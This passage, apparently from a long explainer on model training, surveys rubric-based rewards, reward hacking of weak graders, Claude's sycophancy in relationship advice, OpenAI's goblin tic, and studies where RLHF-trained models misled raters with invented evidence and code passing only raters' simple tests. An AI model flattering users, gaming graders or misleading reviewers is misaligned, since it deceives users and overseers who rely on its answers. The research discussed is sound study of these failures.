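Tests outside the taxonomy can reveal side effects. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the new model's hallucination rate (how often it made up an answer) rose from 49% to 52%, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. These changes are small, and the October training on sensitive conversations may not have caused them.

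### Risk that builds up over a conversation

In 2026 OpenAI moved on to cases where no single message looks alarming. Its February post, *An update on our mental health-related work*, announced evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. The post also reported that a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes a separate model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier messages in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these summaries. A question about medicine doses, for example, may seem harmless unless ChatGPT knows that the user wrote about suicide the day before. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped determine both how ChatGPT should answer and what information it received,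 advising on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should consider it.

In long single conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

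The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false statement in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later, unrelated conversation. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

### Rubrics as rewards

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its taxonomies fed into the reward, but other researchers have published complete recipes for training on rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o mini graded them. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer was

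reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a named pitfall earned 0.9. In another version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, and this worked best.

One of their rubrics shows the danger of adding up points. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. An answer that did the arithmetic correctly and recommended all 780 units could still earn 2.4 of the 5.3 points available across the seven criteria, or 45%. If all 16 answers made this mistake,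 GRPO would reinforce the one with the clearest working.

Awarding points for avoided pitfalls is mostly harmless, though it looks like another loophole. In the chest-pain example, an empty answer would avoid the 8-point penalty and earn 8 out of 31, while HealthBench's formula would give it zero. But for any one prompt, switching formulas only shifts and rescales all the scores, unless HealthBench's range cuts off a negative score. GRPO's advantages are relative to the group, so they stay the same.

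For one set of tests, Gunjal and colleagues used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and kept 1,000 others for evaluation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from an overall rating of 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the grader | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
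| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly outperformed the rating with a reference answer, but the difference in its table is only 0.3 points. Reference answers improved model-written rubrics by almost four points, which is a stronger result. Expert knowledge evidently mattered, although a model could turn it into criteria about as well as physicians could.

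Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, and leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because predicting a model's typical mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. A developer with good evaluation findings wouldn't need to predict these mistakes, since people would already have recorded them.

### How a model games a rubric

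GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing in that study, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may have come from the models exploiting its errors. The models also improved on multiple-choice science questions, which offer much less opportunity to exploit grading errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the problem directly with a similar model. They trained it with either GPT-4o mini or a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models from different companies to check the results.

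Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and counted how many all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Much of the initial 39% was probably ordinary grading error, so the rise is the better evidence of exploitation. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

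HealthBench scores confirmed the damage from the weak grader. The model trained with it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of what it had gained. The model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. Crediting "call an ambulance" in the chest-pain example would be a mistake of the third kind. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was almost the same. Writing each criterion as a single explicit claim might therefore help with any grader.

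Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be detected without a second grader. They showed the trained model the rubric, sampled its answers and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrows as a model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' scores, while the training reward kept rising.

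Better grading didn't fix the other problem they found. Judges with the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so an extra claim could earn points but never lose any, even if it was false. Training on such a rubric therefore encourages the model to keep adding claims.

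*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by preferring criteria that a program can check and showing the grader only the context it needs for each one. This doesn't help with faults that no criterion mentions, so other researchers revise the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria by comparing pairs of answers as the model changes, which improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

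If a model writes the new criteria, though, clinicians may not know what the reward encourages. *ClinAlign* (2026) keeps them involved with less work by having physicians revise rubrics that a model has drafted. It then turns the revised rubrics into general principles, which a model uses to write rubrics for new questions.

### People change their criteria as they grade

Physicians who revise a rubric may also change their minds. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals, all of whom built products with language models, use a tool called EvalGen to judge how well a model had extracted names from tweets. The tool suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and chose automatic checks that matched those grades.

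Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of them twice failed an answer despite thinking it acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

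When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. The study was small and its sessions were short, but Shankar and colleagues doubted that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants changed their criteria in response to what the model wrote, and a new model would write different things.

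A compliance rate can therefore change because the standard has changed. Developers can account for this by grading the old model's answers again under the new criteria, as OpenAI did when it ran its October tests on the August version. Training data also needs to be regraded, because an ideal answer that a clinician wrote under an early draft of a taxonomy may be a poor example under the final one.

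Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, reduce experts' work in revision by asking them to criticise answers instead of writing them. They collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals, who needed under five minutes per question. A model used the critiques to write rubrics and improve the answers. In a blind test, 100 other professionals preferred the revised answers to the ones the first group had ranked highest.

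Revising answers from the experts' votes alone worked about as well overall as using their written critiques, but the improvements differed. Critiques led to more finance-specific additions, while votes were better at revealing irrelevant material to cut. For a medical rubric, written comments would probably be worth the extra minutes, since a vote can't show which warning is missing.

Some disagreement will remain however often people revise the criteria. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a panel of experts rate how human-like a chatbot's replies were, and only about half the replies received unanimous ratings. Their method revises its rubric until an automated grader matches people on the replies they agree about. Where they disagree, the grader only has to give a judgement that some reasonable person might give. The method also puts fatal faults in a separate rubric, so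 an answer can't make up for one with points elsewhere, as the bicarbonate answer could.

This is a fair way to handle questions of tone. It would be riskier for psychosis or suicide, where clinicians may disagree because only some of them have noticed a danger. A developer should at least read those cases before deciding that either answer is acceptable.

### The public's judgement of the Model Spec

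OpenAI asked the public about questions outside clinicians' expertise, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts, explained their choices and rated or wrote criteria. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and OpenAI looked for places where the two rankings differed.

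On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, so the 80% figure depends partly on how the model interpreted it. OpenAI adds that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec.

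OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together, and a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but the automated method can handle far more responses.

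OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. One concern was that more permissive rules might allow large-scale political manipulation, which people ranking single answers had no reason to consider. This is a reasonable cause for caution, but it also means that the public's judgements were only advice and OpenAI made the decisions.

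A sequel, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made the participants' reasons easier to inspect by publishing about 15,000 criteria for 986 of the prompts. Some criteria conflict: for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which simplifies grading but favours the majority's views.

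The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 raters. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the raters' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A reward built from these criteria would therefore serve the average participant better than it would serve many individuals.

OpenAI didn't show participants the final wording of its proposed changes to the Spec, so it can't be sure it understood their views correctly. It could send each proposal to the participants whose rankings prompted it, along with two answers, one written under the old wording and one under the new, and ask which they prefer.

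## Two unwanted behaviours traced back to training in 2026

Clinicians told OpenAI which faults to look for in conversations about mental health, but other faults emerge only when large numbers of people use a model. At the end of April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described one such fault, within a day of each other. Anthropic's model Claude sided too readily with people who asked for advice about their relationships, and Anthropic added training data to correct this. OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, so OpenAI removed a reward and filtered examples of the habit out of its data.

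### Which conversations made Claude sycophantic

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier found that the user wanted personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to deal with a partner, in roughly 38,000 of these (6%).

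A classifier also checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of guidance conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

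Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic, which accounts for a third of the overall sycophancy rate of 9%. Spirituality would have had to make up about 8% of guidance conversations to contribute as much.

The researchers then looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has only one side of a story.

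More frequent pushback can't be the main reason relationship conversations were so much more sycophantic, though. If the sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it held in every domain, pushback in 21% of relationship conversations would produce a rate of 10.9%, and pushback in 15% of other conversations would produce 10.4%. The actual rates were 25% for relationships and about 7% for all other domains together. One-sided accounts probably matter more, or pushback may be more effective in relationship conversations. The 18% figure may also exaggerate the effect of pressure, because Claude can only fail to maintain its position if someone challenges it.

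### Training scenarios built from pushback

Anthropic identified how users pushed back before Claude gave in. Some criticised its first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic used these patterns to write synthetic scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

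In an invented scenario of this kind, a user complains that their partner took six hours to reply to a message. Claude suggests that the partner may have been busy. The user then lists ten older grievances and accuses Claude of taking the partner's side. One answer apologises and calls the partner manipulative. The other acknowledges that the user is hurt and says that the grievances sound serious if accurate, but that Claude still can't judge the partner from one person's account. A good grader would prefer the second answer, and training could then make such answers more likely. Anthropic doesn't say how it turned the grades into a training signal, but two graded answers to one prompt are enough for a comparison.

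With synthetic scenarios, the developers can vary the kind of pressure and produce many examples of it without training on anyone's private troubles. But the scenarios cover only the patterns the researchers recognised, and the constitution has to be clear enough for a model to grade against.

### Continuing conversations that had gone wrong

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations about personal guidance in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o instead used feedback from such buttons as part of the reward.

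The researchers gave the new model part of such a conversation and presented the earlier model's answers as the new model's own, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a frank answer is harder to give after several flattering ones than at the start. The researchers then graded only the new answer.

On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Claude Mythos Preview was also less sycophantic than earlier models, and both new models improved across the other guidance domains. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but noted that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user asked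 for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

The test measures behaviour under unusually difficult conditions, so its rates can't show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. It may also favour newer models. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 25% of all conversations, but in different ones. On a test built from the older model's failures, the newer model would look much better even though it is no better overall. How much this affected the comparison depends on how many of the failures came from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't report that number.

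To protect users' privacy, the researchers relied on graders built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They revised the graders' prompts and checked only a small subset of the results by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read. Anthropic warns that the graders may have misclassified some conversations, and it doesn't report in its post how often the researchers disagreed with the graders.

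Such mistakes would affect the low rates most. If the classifier missed 20% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a measured rate of 9% would correspond to a true rate of about 5%, and a measured 25% to about 27%, so relationships would still stand out. The domain rates would be less reliable if the classifier made different mistakes in different domains, for example by treating respect for a user's religious beliefs as flattery.

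Anthropic also says that it can't determine how much of the improvement the new data caused, because many things change between model generations and it had no version of the new models trained without the data. The improvement in other domains makes this harder to judge. Training on relationships could have taught Claude to resist pressure in general, but an unrelated change could also have made the new models less sycophantic everywhere. Training another model without the relationship scenarios would distinguish between these explanations, although that may be expensive for a model of this size.

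### From complaints about tone to a count of goblins

The fault in OpenAI's models was easier to measure but took longer to recognise. Users had objected to GPT-4o's flattery almost at once, but a single "little goblin" in an answer seems harmless, and no failing test indicated a problem.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, but says they didn't look especially alarming at the time.

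Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI checked where the words appeared and found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

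The personality's system prompt explained some of the difference, since it told the model to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so the company suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

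OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that the words themselves raised the scores, because an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing each goblin with a plainer word and scoring the answers again would have helped to separate these effects, much as Meta removed emojis before its reward model scored the text.

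This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The same network produces both kinds of response, so rewarding a style in one setting can make it more likely in another.

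### Removing the cause and the traces it had left

Answers from reinforcement learning had also ended up in later training data. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs were common too, but most mentions of them were legitimate.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and ChatGPT mentioned the creatures less often. It then removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that produced most mentions but left the model's habits unchanged. Removing the reward meant that future training wouldn't reward the habit, but fine-tuning on old answers could still teach it. Filtering those answers while keeping the reward would have let the habit return.

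GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without that personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which rules out goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Such an instruction can quickly hide a habit but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction.

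The company's account doesn't include a count of goblin mentions from a model trained after the full repair, so the evidence for the cause is stronger than the evidence that the repair worked. Word filters can also remove useful examples, such as discussions of trolls in Norwegian folklore or pigeons in a city square. Meta had already found that a quality filter could remove the hardest coding problems from Llama 3's data.

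OpenAI had an easier behaviour to trace than Anthropic, since a program can count the word "goblin", while deciding whether advice is sycophantic requires judgement. OpenAI also found a specific reward that it could remove. Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude gave in but found no single reward or dataset that had caused the behaviour, so adding examples of better answers was a reasonable repair. If OpenAI had only added goblin-free answers, the Nerdy reward would have kept counteracting them.

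### How a preference compounds

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a particular tic. The tic then appears more often in the answers the model generates during reinforcement learning. When developers reuse these answers for fine-tuning, the model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

A small model of selection shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that developers generate two answers to each prompt, keep one and train the next model on the answers they keep. Let p be the share of answers that contain the tic, and q the probability of keeping the answer with the tic when only one of the two has it. The share among the answers they keep is

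new share = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers prompts where both answers have the tic, and the second covers prompts where only one does. If selection favours neither answer (q = 0.5), the share doesn't change. If it slightly favours the tic (q = 0.6), a share of 1% becomes 1.2%. Nobody would notice that in a single round, but the next model starts from 1.2%, so the share keeps growing.

The table is based on the assumption that each new model produces the tic exactly as often as it appears in the model's training data. It also shows the effect of mixing in human-written text, 1% of which contains the tic.

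| Human text in each round's data | Share with the tic after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 29% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 46% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With these numbers, the tic stays rare only if human text makes up more than about a sixth of the data. A smaller share slows its growth, but the tic still becomes common. The real process was more complicated because OpenAI combined several rewards and sources of data, but the example shows why a weak preference deserves attention if its results go back into training.

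Researchers have studied the same process mathematically in models that train repeatedly on their own selected outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, selection by people gradually moves a model towards the outputs they like best. This helps when the selection reflects what people want from the model, but the process amplifies an incidental feature just as reliably if the selection favours it.

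*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The simulated selection favoured aeroplanes, so the model produced more of them with each round of retraining. Mixing in real pictures kept its output closer to the original collection, but a limited amount wasn't enough when the selection was deliberately harmful.

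These results assume that the preference stays the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers what happens when people's tastes change in response to the model's output, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of variety as the main risks. If this happened with ChatGPT, users who became fond of goblins might reward them even after OpenAI had removed the original incentive.

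### When more human selection makes a model worse

The 2024 result supports having people select more of the training data to correct a bad habit when a single model learns only from its own outputs. But developers often train one model on another's answers, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that selecting more data can then make a model worse by its own users' standards.

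One analysis covers two models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real data, unselected model outputs and outputs that people have selected. Each model's mixture includes some of the other's outputs. The selected data can cause harm in two ways. First, some of it may reflect the preferences of the other model's users. Second, even if the selected data at first improves a model, the other model changes in response, and its new outputs may undo more than the initial improvement.

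In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, a text model writes captions for an image model, and each is described by two numbers. Users care only about the text model's first number. Selected captions push the two numbers by (1, −1), so without the image model, the users' score would rise by 1. After allowing for the way the models influence each other, the change at the point where both would remain stable is

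(1 × 1 − 1.5 × 1, 1.5 × 1 − 4 × 1) = (−0.5, −2.5)

The score therefore falls by 0.5. With these numbers, however, the models would never settle at the stable point, because under repeated training some deviations from it would grow by a factor of about 1.64 with each exchange between the models. Reducing the influence slightly, from 1.5 to 1.2, gives (−0.2, −2.8). The models do settle there, and the score still falls.

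The general result relies on several assumptions. The training loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and its slope must change smoothly. The training data also mustn't change too sharply when the models change, and including enough real data in every round is one way to ensure this. Under these conditions the two models settle at a stable point, and the theory describes how slightly more human selection would change the score there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to verify for modern neural networks, whose loss generally isn't bowl-shaped.

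They therefore also tested two image models trained on CIFAR-10. A formula based on hue replaced human selectors, and it favoured warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. In each round, half of each model's 8,000 training pictures were real and half were selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected pictures for the warm-coloured model, which raised the selected share to 60%.

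The extra selection raised this model's score when at most 30% of its generated pictures came from the other model, and lowered it when the share was larger. Some of the added pictures came from the model with the opposite preference, so the extra selection also added more of the wrong colours. The preferences were extreme enough to make some pictures almost a single colour, and Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test that proves the effect can happen. The experiment doesn't show how often the effect happens in commercial training.

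Developers should record where selected data came from and what the selectors were asked to favour. An answer chosen because it sounded nerdy may be a poor example for a model that serves everyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest using more real data, taking fewer selected outputs from other models, or keeping data from different models separate when the models' preferences conflict.

Their experiment used two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. In this test, the summariser trained only on short texts and the paraphraser only on long articles. Each model's score on its own task barely changed, but it behaved differently on the other kind of text. A developer who tested only the intended task would have missed the change.

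### An agent traces a fault and people approve the repair

OpenAI used an agent to compare answers during its goblin investigation. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), published by IQuest Research, describes an agent that did more of the diagnosis itself. IQuest-Q1 is an open-weight model that works mainly through a computer's command line. A tool-call schema specifies a tool's name and the information it needs. The model handled familiar schemas well but could fail with unfamiliar ones, and in one long task it made 35 errors by using the wrong names or parameters.

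An agent built on the model traced the failures across 6,054 tool calls. It found that the training data relied heavily on a single schema and preprocessing had left some records in which the call didn't match the tool's definition. In an invented example, the definition requires a "file_path", but the recorded call supplies a "filename". A model trained on such records learns to ignore the definition. The agent proposed removing these inconsistencies and adding examples with many different schemas.

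Human experts reviewed the diagnosis and proposed repair before approving the training run. The agent then prepared the data and the experiment, which used 2.35 billion tokens and 938.7 GPU hours. The team tested the resulting model on both new schemas and ones it had trained on, and checked whether other abilities had got worse. *IQuest-Q1* gives no scores from these tests, so readers can't tell how well the repair worked.

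*LoopTool* (2025) removes people from this part of the process. A judge model looks for errors in the training labels and corrects them, and another step creates harder examples from the trained model's failures. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 32-billion-parameter model that had generated its data. Tool calls suit this approach because many mistakes in them have a definite correction.

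Human approval is most useful when reviewers can check the agent's evidence for themselves. IQuest's experts could count the schemas in the data and compare a sample of calls with their definitions. If an agent instead reported that Claude had become too agreeable, reviewers would have to read the conversations and decide what a frank answer should have been.

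## Experiments on raters who are misled

If raters misjudge answers, a developer can carry out every step of the cycle correctly and still make the model worse. This happened when OpenAI's raters rewarded copied summaries. The researchers could see the copying, but wrong answers that look right are harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. This let them compare the answers raters approved with the correct ones, before and after training.

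### More approval for the same number of correct answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. Raters were given the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The researchers had dismissed ten others, mostly for poor accuracy in a training phase.

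The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged whether it was correct. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one.

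The models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers ran the training twice for the reading task, each time with a different reward model. Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
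| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The table also contains enough information to work out where the extra approval came from. A rater makes an error by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. If the share of correct answers stays the same, then, as shares of all answers,

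change in wrong answers approved = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

change in right answers approved = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

For programming, approved wrong programs rose by 14.35 points and approved right programs fell by 0.05, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward for reading, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8. These figures are approximate because correctness rose slightly.

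Error rates rose for most raters (71% with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. Raters didn't try less hard, either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. On a question about open-access journals, it backed a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled code, so raters relied on a few simple tests, which the code passed. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the rater wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the rater find the mistake.

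### What the rewards could and couldn't measure

The two reward models for the reading task were trained on human judgements. One used judgements of answers and arguments that people made without a time limit, and the other used about 39,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models.

The programming reward involved no human judgements. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two raters. It imitated a hurried rater reasonably well, but the result shows the effect of training against a weak check, not what a reward model trained on programmers' own comparisons would have learned.

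The reading results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could judge little except how plausible the argument sounded. According to Chandna and colleagues, the code also cut the passages given to the model in training so heavily that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. A model that can't determine the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for whichever answer it picks.

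When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in the run with the general reward, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't repeat the other two runs, and they call their own evidence partial. They don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It's better evidence about the narrower case where the reward can't detect a mistake and the model can't easily avoid one. This can happen in practice, for instance if a reward model scores a summary of a long contract without access to the contract. The programming result is stronger evidence because its reward came from running the program, but it involved one small model and ten raters.

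### Confident answers

A confident tone can hide mistakes even when no one has trained a model to use one to win approval. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions about style. Crowdworkers marked the faults in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

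| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. At best, they caught about one in eleven of the errors in authoritative answers and just over half of those in cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, and their rates are imprecise because the sample contained only about 60 answers per style. But a 22-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

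Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and their scores correlated with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68). A reward model trained on such scores would probably favour assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than other models of the same quality, although the models also differed in other ways. The error rates are for models from 2023, but the influence of tone may well last longer because it depends more on the reader than on the model.

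### Long answers

A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training to measure how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

| Source of comparisons | Average length, before → after (tokens) | Share of reward gain left at similar length |
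|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human judgements | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange, users' votes | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, generated by a model | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and relied on a small number of easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won.

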